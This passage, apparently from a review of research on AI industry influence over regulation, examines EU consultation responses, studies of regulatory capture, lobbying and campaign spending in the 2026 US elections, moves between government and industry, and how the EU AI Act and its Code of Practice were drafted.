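Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, but on average they rated mandatory requirements above 4. If every answer was either 4 or 5, their average of 4.18 would mean that 18% of business answers were "very important", compared with 72% for non-governmental organisations. On this reading, the groups agreed that there should be rules but differed a good deal in how strongly they felt about them. The real gap may be wider, because many of the other organisations had little room to give higher ratings on this scale.

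Technology businesses were not clearly more hostile to rules than other businesses. Their predicted rating for the requirements was 4.06, against 4.22 for other businesses, and the difference could easily be chance. They seemed somewhat less worried about AI's dangers, but that result was also weak, and the analysis included only 52 technology businesses.

The gap between businesses and other groups was larger in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The predicted business rating for mandatory requirements fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to about 4.1 where it was strongest. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that businesses in these countries had more to gain from an open European market, while other organisations there had already experienced more of AI's problems. If so, governments that host successful AI companies will face the sharpest disagreement over how strict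 the rules should be.

A company can easily support a requirement for human oversight before anyone has written it. Similarly, the questionnaire asked about "clear" liability and safety rules, and a company could want clear rules that rarely make it pay. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in its comments that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation". In June 2023, after the European Parliament had settled on a detailed text for the AI Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer regulation. Businesses may still have been sincere in 2020, since they could have accepted the principle and disliked the details.

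The Commission also chose the six requirements, so the ratings show what organisations thought of its agenda, not what they would have put on their own agendas. The replies were written more than two years before ChatGPT was released and concern AI in general, so they are a weak guide to what frontier AI companies want now. Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences and left the question of who influenced the final law to later research.

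### Signs of capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied influence more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They use "Big AI" for the handful of companies that build and spread large AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. They listed 27 mechanisms that they believe enable capture and looked for them in 100 news articles.

| Group of mechanisms | Examples |
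|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials who join companies or own shares in them |
| Market influence | Setting industry standards without other interested groups |
| Evading the law | Ignoring or misinterpreting laws, moving to places with weaker rules |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | Funding research, playing down risks, officials repeating the industry's arguments |

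The researchers found 249 instances of capture in the 100 articles, and only 11 articles contained none. These figures may not show how common capture is, because that depends on how the researchers chose the articles.

Twenty-five articles came from a collection that the team's experts had built up over ten months of weekly discussions about capture. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately chose articles on regulation and the capture of public debate for this collection. They also used the discussions to draft the list of mechanisms, so the list was very likely to fit these articles. The researchers used the articles mainly to check that the list worked.

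They chose the other 75 articles more systematically. They searched for news about AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain around the first three AI summits and got 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, because an outside comparison of news sites had rated it highly for reliability. They then filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "regulat" and "antitrust", picked out 181 relevant articles by title, and sampled 75. Reuters is a sensible choice for factual reporting, but searching for company names and "antitrust" probably brought in more stories about corporate misconduct than a random sample of AI policy news would have.

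Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither set is a reliable measure of how common lobbying is, because journalists report what is new or unusual, and a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official is neither. Even so, 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism from the list.

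Two members of the team labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the other 35. Exact matches are hard to reach when an article can have several of 27 mechanisms, so the low number is weaker evidence of unreliable labelling than it seems. It also isn't comparable with the 76% agreement in the audit of the White House promises, where researchers answered yes-or-no questions. The 35 articles without any overlap are a bigger problem, because two trained people read the same text and agreed on none of the mechanisms in it.

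The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one article described a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, which was meant to help Mistral build ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team decided that coercion requires an explicit threat, and removed the label. This decision was sensible, and discussion is a recognised way to catch mistakes, but the total of 249 depends on many such decisions. Another team with the same list could get quite a different total.

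Some of the mechanisms are also doubtful signs of capture. One of the most frequent was ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law and pays a large fine has done something wrong, but the fine shows that the regulator is enforcing the law. Publicly complaining about unfair rules also counts as a mechanism, as does lobbying, whatever the company asks for. The list has no entry for a company that corrects an error in a draft rule or asks for a stricter one. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, most of the 249 instances would be reasons to investigate, because the articles rarely show that policy shifted away from the public interest or that a company caused the shift.

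Birhane and colleagues likewise write that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" between the mechanisms and what regulators did. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, and their project page describes the industry's control of regulation as a "significant threat to rule of law". In *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the University of Edinburgh tells the public of "many examples" of large donations and of officials who own shares in regulated companies. The paper itself counted ten revolving-door cases, four of which involved an official who still held a stake. The warnings may be justified, but they need evidence other than these counts.

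The study is more useful for showing which arguments were made for light regulation. Arguments that the researchers saw as justifying capture appeared in 49 articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. In eight articles, officials repeated the industry's position alongside an argument about competitiveness. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two around the Bletchley and Seoul summits to about three around Paris in early 2025. This may be because companies became more active, but the American government had also just changed, and Reuters may have written more about the subject.

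### Comparing the four studies

The studies differ in what they counted and in whom they counted as industry.

| Study | Material | What the researchers recorded | Who counts as industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* | 2,664 comments to US agencies | Citations | Any firm, with trade groups separate |
| Leach | 6 Senate hearings | Shared assumptions | Technology companies, large and small |
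| Tallberg and colleagues | 505 replies to an EU consultation | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Any firm or business association |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | 27 kinds of conduct | Mainly large AI and technology companies |

The studies agree most closely on what businesses argue. European businesses gave lower ratings to mandatory requirements, and their comments warned about innovation. Senate witnesses defended innovation and the American lead over China, and the same themes appeared in the news articles. Officials also made these arguments in both the hearings and the articles. These findings fit the emphasis on agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' interviews. This agreement across different materials is probably the firmest result here, although the researchers had read much of the same earlier work on capture and may have been inclined to see the same things.

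Tran and colleagues found little support for capture through comments, while Birhane and colleagues found mechanisms of capture nearly everywhere in news articles. These findings are compatible because the first study counted references in documents, while the second labelled many kinds of behaviour, most of which could never appear in a comment. For example, a company could send an agency a four-page comment with few references, have dinner with a minister, and persuade newspapers that regulation would let China win. Its comment would look harmless in the first study, but its other activities could receive several labels in the second. Tran and colleagues cite the news study as evidence that the industry has a strong advantage in the media.

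The studies' results also differ partly because they classified trade associations differently. Tallberg and colleagues treated them as businesses, while Tran and colleagues counted them separately. For texts of equal length, trade groups cited 1.67 times as much as firms, so combining the two would narrow the gap between industry and everyone else. Some gap would remain because civil society groups and universities cited more than either, though their lead over trade groups was too small to rule out chance.

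The evidence also conflicts, though less sharply, on whether businesses oppose regulation at all. The European ratings, which came from businesses answering general questions in 2020, suggest that they accept it. The hearings and news articles contain many warnings against it, from people reacting to particular proposals several years later. A business can consistently accept regulation in general and object to particular proposals.

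None of the four studies measured influence on decisions, which would require evidence of what officials had planned beforehand. Suppose companies and civil society groups each ask an agency for 50 changes to a draft rule, and the agency makes 20 of the companies' changes and 10 of the civil society groups'. If internal documents show that officials had already planned 13 of the companies' changes and 3 of the civil society groups', then each side persuaded the agency to make seven changes, even though the agency made twice as many of the changes companies requested.

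Researchers have tried simpler versions of this test on American rules outside AI. According to Tran and colleagues, studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found at best weak links between the two. Researchers have less material in AI policy, because there are few final rules and agencies rarely publish internal drafts. But legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so researchers can see which sentences changed and look for who asked for the change.

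## Records of lobbying, campaign money and job moves

Comments and transcripts show what companies argue in public. Researchers depend on records that companies or officials must publish by law to learn what companies spend, whom they meet and whom they hire. These records differ a good deal from place to place.

| Record | Where | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying filings | United States | Quarterly spending, topics and bills, names of lobbyists | Which officials they met, the cost of each topic |
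| Election filings | United States | Donors to campaign committees, spending on each candidate | Most donors to allied non-profits |
| Transparency register and meeting lists | European Union | Each organisation's budget and number of lobbyists, meetings with the European Commission | Most contact with national governments |
| Ministers' meetings | United Kingdom | Date, organisation and a few words on the purpose | What anyone said, most meetings with advisers and junior officials |
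| Advice on jobs after office | United Kingdom, France | Conditions on a former minister's new job | Whether the person kept to them |
| Officials' financial disclosures | United States | Holdings, in broad bands of value | Exact values |

*AI Lobby Expands* explains that American companies must file a report each quarter if they discuss specific laws and rules with officials or their staff. But an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register. A chief executive who has dinner with the president will normally fall below that limit, so the filings leave out some of the best access any company has. No general American law requires officials to list the people they meet.

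In Britain, ministers publish their meetings, but companies don't have to disclose what they spend on lobbying. The British lobbying register covers only consultants who work for clients, so OpenAI's own policy staff don't have to be on it. The EU asks for both lobbying budgets and meetings, though organisations estimate their own budgets.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

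Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology firm. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of 2026.

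These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, not just its lobbying on AI policy. Each quarter, a company reports one sum and a list of topics, and Meta's topics include children's safety online, privacy and competition law. If a company reports $5 million and lists ten topics, one of which is AI, it may have spent $200,000 on AI or $4 million, and the form would look the same. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, makes the same point about Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to interpret because nearly all their lobbying relates to AI. But that lobbying includes data centres, copyright and government contracts, so only part of their spending concerns severe risks.

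Counting the organisations that mention AI avoids this problem but creates another. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, makes these counts by searching the forms for the term. The counts appear in Henshall, in *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and in a Truthout article.

| Year | Organisations lobbying the US government on AI |
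|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 |
| 2023 | 451 |
| 2024 | 648 |
| 2025 | 774 |

The number of organisations lobbying on AI has grown by 72% since 2023, but most of them don't build AI. *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power, counts every lobbyist who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. A hospital lobbyist who raised AI once therefore counts the same as an OpenAI lobbyist who works on it full time. Software and services companies employed 30% of the lobbyists counted, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance, media and defence.

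Sludge (2026) reports 3,570 AI lobbyists, or 26% of all registered lobbyists, up 168% from 2022. It is unclear how much of that growth came after 2023. An earlier report by Public Citizen found more than 3,400 AI lobbyists in 2023, which would mean that growth almost stopped. But the two reports used different methods and imply different totals for 2022, about 1,330 in the newer report and 1,700 in the older one, so comparing them could be badly misleading.

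### Meetings in Brussels and London

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The Bletchley Park guest list of the same year was far less one-sided, so the guest list of a famous event may be a poor guide to who meets officials the rest of the time.

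The count doesn't show whether officials turned civil society away, because the Commission doesn't publish the requests it refuses. Companies may have asked for more meetings, since more companies than charities work on AI and they have more staff to make requests. Officials who wanted balanced advice would still have had to seek out civil society groups, and the 12 meetings suggest that they seldom did.

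Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also added up what the digital industry declares in the EU register. Its declared yearly spending on lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, and its lobbyists rose from the equivalent of 699 full-time staff to 890. These figures cover the whole industry, from social media to telecoms, so, like Meta's total in Washington, they don't separate lobbying on AI from lobbying on other issues.

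British records are better for checking a single meeting than for finding a trend. Each department publishes its own list, and an entry may describe the purpose only as a discussion of AI. A reader can't tell from such an entry whether the minister asked a company about dangerous capabilities or about where it plans to build a data centre.

### The campaign groups of 2026

Two networks of AI donors opposed each other in the 2026 elections to Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants AI safeguards, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is wrong about those elections, though it may be nearly true of the industry as a whole.

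Both networks consist mainly of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or plan their spending with them. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
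| Largest known individual donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other Anthropic staff, about $2.2 million |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million across 50 races | $23.3 million across 14 races, before the general election |
| Allied non-profit | Build American AI, with undisclosed donors | Public First Action, with mostly undisclosed donors |

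The spending figures come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of the Citation Needed tracker run by the writer Molly White. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the same large donors for Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Jan Leike, the former OpenAI safety leader, was one of the Anthropic donors and gave $400,000.

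Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on friendly candidates in both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies. By April 2026, it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee had declared only about $75 million by then. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, but nobody outside the network can check.

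Spending can be as hard to trace as income. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The super PACs deny wrongdoing, Bloomberg (2026) reports.

### What Anthropic's money could pay for

White's tracker describes Anthropic as Public First's chief funder, which is probably too simple. The company gave the parent non-profit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both donations were for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence any candidate's election.

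Anthropic did not mention this limit in February, and news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising. The company disclosed the limit only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Until then, politicians who favoured stricter rules may have thought they had a richer ally than they did.

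The limit may also matter less than it seems to. A non-profit of this kind can't make election work its main activity, which people usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for policy education, the group could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and still be under half. Education and election work are also hard to separate. Transformer describes an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. That may count as education, because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

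Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest, even though this side of the debate asks AI companies for transparency. Anthropic also has a committee, AnthroPAC, that can give directly to candidates. Its employees fund it, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each may give at most $5,000 a year.

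### What the money achieved in the elections

The largest fight was over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which chose the party's candidate for Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was one of the candidates. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress but did not gain an ally there.

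| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's groups for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, then $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
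| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |

The last three rows come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a separate group that describes itself as workers and activists, opposed candidates of both parties (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Trackers disagree on some sums, and their figures for South Carolina range from about $4.1 million to $5.2 million.

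In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the general election was a weak test of what the money can do. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent much more on primaries, a total of $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Bores.

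The groups can also improve their record by backing people who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such donations don't change who gets elected, but they probably buy goodwill from future legislators.

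The defeats also don't show that AI money repels voters. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres. According to Stan, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) instead cites the Iran war and rising costs, which hurt Republicans everywhere. Under either explanation, a Republican backed by AI money would have done badly.

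White suggests that this kind of money influences legislators mainly through fear. A legislator who saw $8 million spent in New York might quietly drop a bill, and no filing would record that decision. Bores, however, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### Moves between government and the industry

Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley Park summit, became a part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. Both companies had attended the summit. The British committee that advised on former ministers' jobs warned that people could see the appointments as giving the companies unfair access to government. It told Sunak not to lobby the government for them, advise them on government contracts or use confidential information from his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would advise on broad economic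 and geopolitical trends and give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded.

The first two conditions expired in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office. The committee had no legal power to punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government closed it the same month the appointments became public. Nothing suggests that Sunak broke the conditions or shaped the summit with a later job in mind. The more general concern about such moves is that ministers have a reason not to antagonize AI companies if they know those companies hire former ministers.

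Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, helped found the AI company Mistral in 2023 as an adviser and shareholder. According to the French press, he paid about €176 for shares that were worth some €23 million by the end of that year. France's ethics authority had told him not to lobby the government for three years after he left office. The ban did not prevent him from speaking publicly about European AI rules, or from advising the government on generative AI as a member of a committee.

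In the United States, investors have moved into government. David Sacks, a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The post was formally part-time, so he could stay at the firm. He sold many holdings, and White House ethics waivers let him work on AI policy while keeping others. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Official disclosures did not give the value of his remaining stakes, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large enough to matter.

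Andreessen Horowitz appears in several of these records. Its founders fund Leading the Future, people with ties to the firm sit on the president's science council and the AI task force, and a former partner, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI. These connections are spread across election filings, membership lists and ethics forms, and no official record combines them.

Defenders of such appointments point to the shortage of expertise in government, an argument that is strongest for the institutes that test models. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving went to the British one after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from government to industry, as Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025. A government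 that banned all such moves would probably find it harder to recruit engineers.

But officials keep their knowledge when they sell their shares, so this argument supports hiring investors much more than it supports letting them keep their stakes. Research on lobbyists also suggests that clients pay for more than knowledge. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, although they still knew as much about policy.

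### Whether the money changes policy

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and investors before the 2026 elections. It argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists credit the industry's lobbying campaign for the lack of any federal AI law. They may be right, but Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills before it, and many of the bills that fail are ones no company opposes.

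Lobbying and outcomes can also be correlated without one causing the other. Suppose a legislature considers 100 mild AI bills and 100 strict ones, and that 60% of the mild bills and 20% of the strict ones pass whether or not companies lobby against them. If companies oppose 10 of the mild bills and 90 of the strict ones, about 24 of the 100 bills they oppose will pass, compared with 56 of the 100 they don't, even though lobbying has no effect.

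| | Mild bills passed | Strict bills passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lobbied against 100 bills | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 24% |
| Companies ignored 100 bills | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 56% |

Bills that companies opposed passed less than half as often, even though the lobbying had no effect. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because effective lobbying can look useless if companies spend most when they are about to lose.

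Changes in policy may also cause lobbying. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found that after the United States sharply cut the number of visas for skilled foreign workers in 2004, companies that relied on these visas, many of them in technology, shifted their lobbying towards immigration. The rise in AI lobbying since 2023 is probably, at least in part, a similar response, because governments began to prepare AI rules that year. The Project On Government Oversight notes that at least 99 AI bills are before the current Congress.

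Experiments give firmer evidence, though mostly about access to officials. In 2013 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment did not test whether anyone changed a vote afterwards.

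Karam Kang's study of energy bills in Congress estimated lobbying's effect on policy. Lobbying changed a bill's chance of becoming law very slightly, but companies earned back more than twice what they spent because so much money depended on the result. The same could be true for AI. If a rule would cost a company $1 billion, cutting its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $5 million, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

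No study seems to have tested for such an effect with frontier AI companies. Researchers could use the 2026 elections to do so, by comparing how members vote on AI in districts where a network's candidate narrowly won and in districts where one narrowly lost. But the networks avoided most close general elections, so there may be too few of these districts to learn much.

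## Case histories of AI laws in the European Union, California and New York

Researchers can compare successive drafts of a law to check which requests from companies, campaign groups and governments reached the text. Political scientists call this method process tracing.

A match between a company's request and a change in a draft law is only weak evidence of influence by itself, because the drafters may already have planned the change or made it for another reason. The order of events can help settle this. It also helps to record the requests that failed, because a company that asks for many changes will probably get a few even if it has no influence.

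The EU's AI Act, two California bills and New York's RAISE Act are documented well enough for this kind of comparison. All four regulate developers of the most capable models, and many of the same companies lobbied on them.

### The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the proposal took its system of checks from European product safety law. The rules for an AI system depended on its intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would face strict "high-risk" requirements, while most video games would face none. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, could both amend the proposal.

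This design did not suit a model like GPT-3, which people could use for almost anything, and by 2022 lawmakers were discussing whether to treat such general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply a model to a risky task. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, revealed OpenAI's paper to the public the following June.

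By then Parliament had approved a text that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of duties for developers of "foundation models", a category OpenAI had encouraged lawmakers to create, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

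The order of events makes OpenAI's success look smaller. In December 2022, three months after receiving the paper, the Council still wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament wrote its version after ChatGPT launched and added duties that OpenAI had not wanted, such as publishing a summary of copyrighted training material. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon took this back. OpenAI may well have helped to keep its models out of the high-risk category, but it had less success with the duties imposed on them instead.

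The next challenge came from governments. In a November 2023 paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions (Euractiv, *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, and the three governments opposed "un-tested norms". They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. Google and Microsoft had been making a similar argument.

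European companies were more directly involved in this episode than American ones. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both built foundation models and had pressed their governments for lighter rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Emmanuel Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. But France and Germany also wanted their own successful AI companies, and might have resisted strict rules even without lobbying. American developers stood to gain from the proposal whatever the two governments' motives were.

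Negotiators reached a deal that December after about 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, but not from those on systemic risk.

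How much the companies won depends on which draft the final Act is compared with. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory say the deal severely weakened most of the binding duties on these models and left important protections to a voluntary code. That is partly fair compared with Parliament's text. But the Act has binding duties and fines, which make it much stricter than the three governments' paper, and the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) calls the new chapter necessary but "patchy", and notes that the threshold would have covered only the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

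Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. This annoyed members of Parliament, who had been told that Mistral's needs were a matter of European independence.

### The drafts of the Code of Practice

The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

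Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice from the autumn of 2024, with contributions from about 1,000 participants. They released drafts in November, December and March, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The best account of what companies asked for is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. The two campaign groups may have chosen one-sided examples, but they quote wording that readers can compare with the drafts.

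Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes. At the larger meetings, these organisations had to type in questions beforehand and vote on them, and the Commission's AI Office usually answered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got a separate workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

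Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. The others did outnumber the developers, but the developers could speak to the drafters without the others present.

The investigation also found that consultants who helped the AI Office to run the process had ties to model developers. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and a research centre in the same consortium had several large technology companies as paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. The consultants summarised some of the written comments for the drafters and so could have influenced the text, but nobody has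 shown that they slanted a summary.

The clearest match between a request and a new draft concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for the drafters to make this assessment optional. The third draft made it optional, although civil society groups had wanted the opposite.

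There is still a plausible legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also discriminate. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, calls this reading too narrow because the Act's introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters may have chosen the narrow reading themselves, or the companies' papers may have persuaded them. Several members of Parliament urged the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025).

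The final Code, published in July 2025, only partly reversed the change. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they largely decide for themselves whether discrimination counts as one.

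Companies also did well on copyright. Under the second draft, they were expected to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information, and the final Code dropped the provision. Companies had less success with outside testing. Industry bodies still complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments after the third draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, but the final Code requires independent evaluators in most cases.

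Companies could bargain by threatening not to sign the Code of Practice. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission treated signatures as a measure of success and gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to a late version of the Code. Nemitz, who was a Commission official, and Oueslati argue that this was a mistake, because the Commission could have made the Code generally valid without the companies' consent. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government added to the pressure with a letter opposing the Code.

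Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, as it had said it would. The process had produced a text that most leading developers would accept, including its requirement for a safety framework. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion.

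### Delay for one part of the Act, enforcement for another

In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But that November it proposed a delay in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the Council approved by the end of June 2026.

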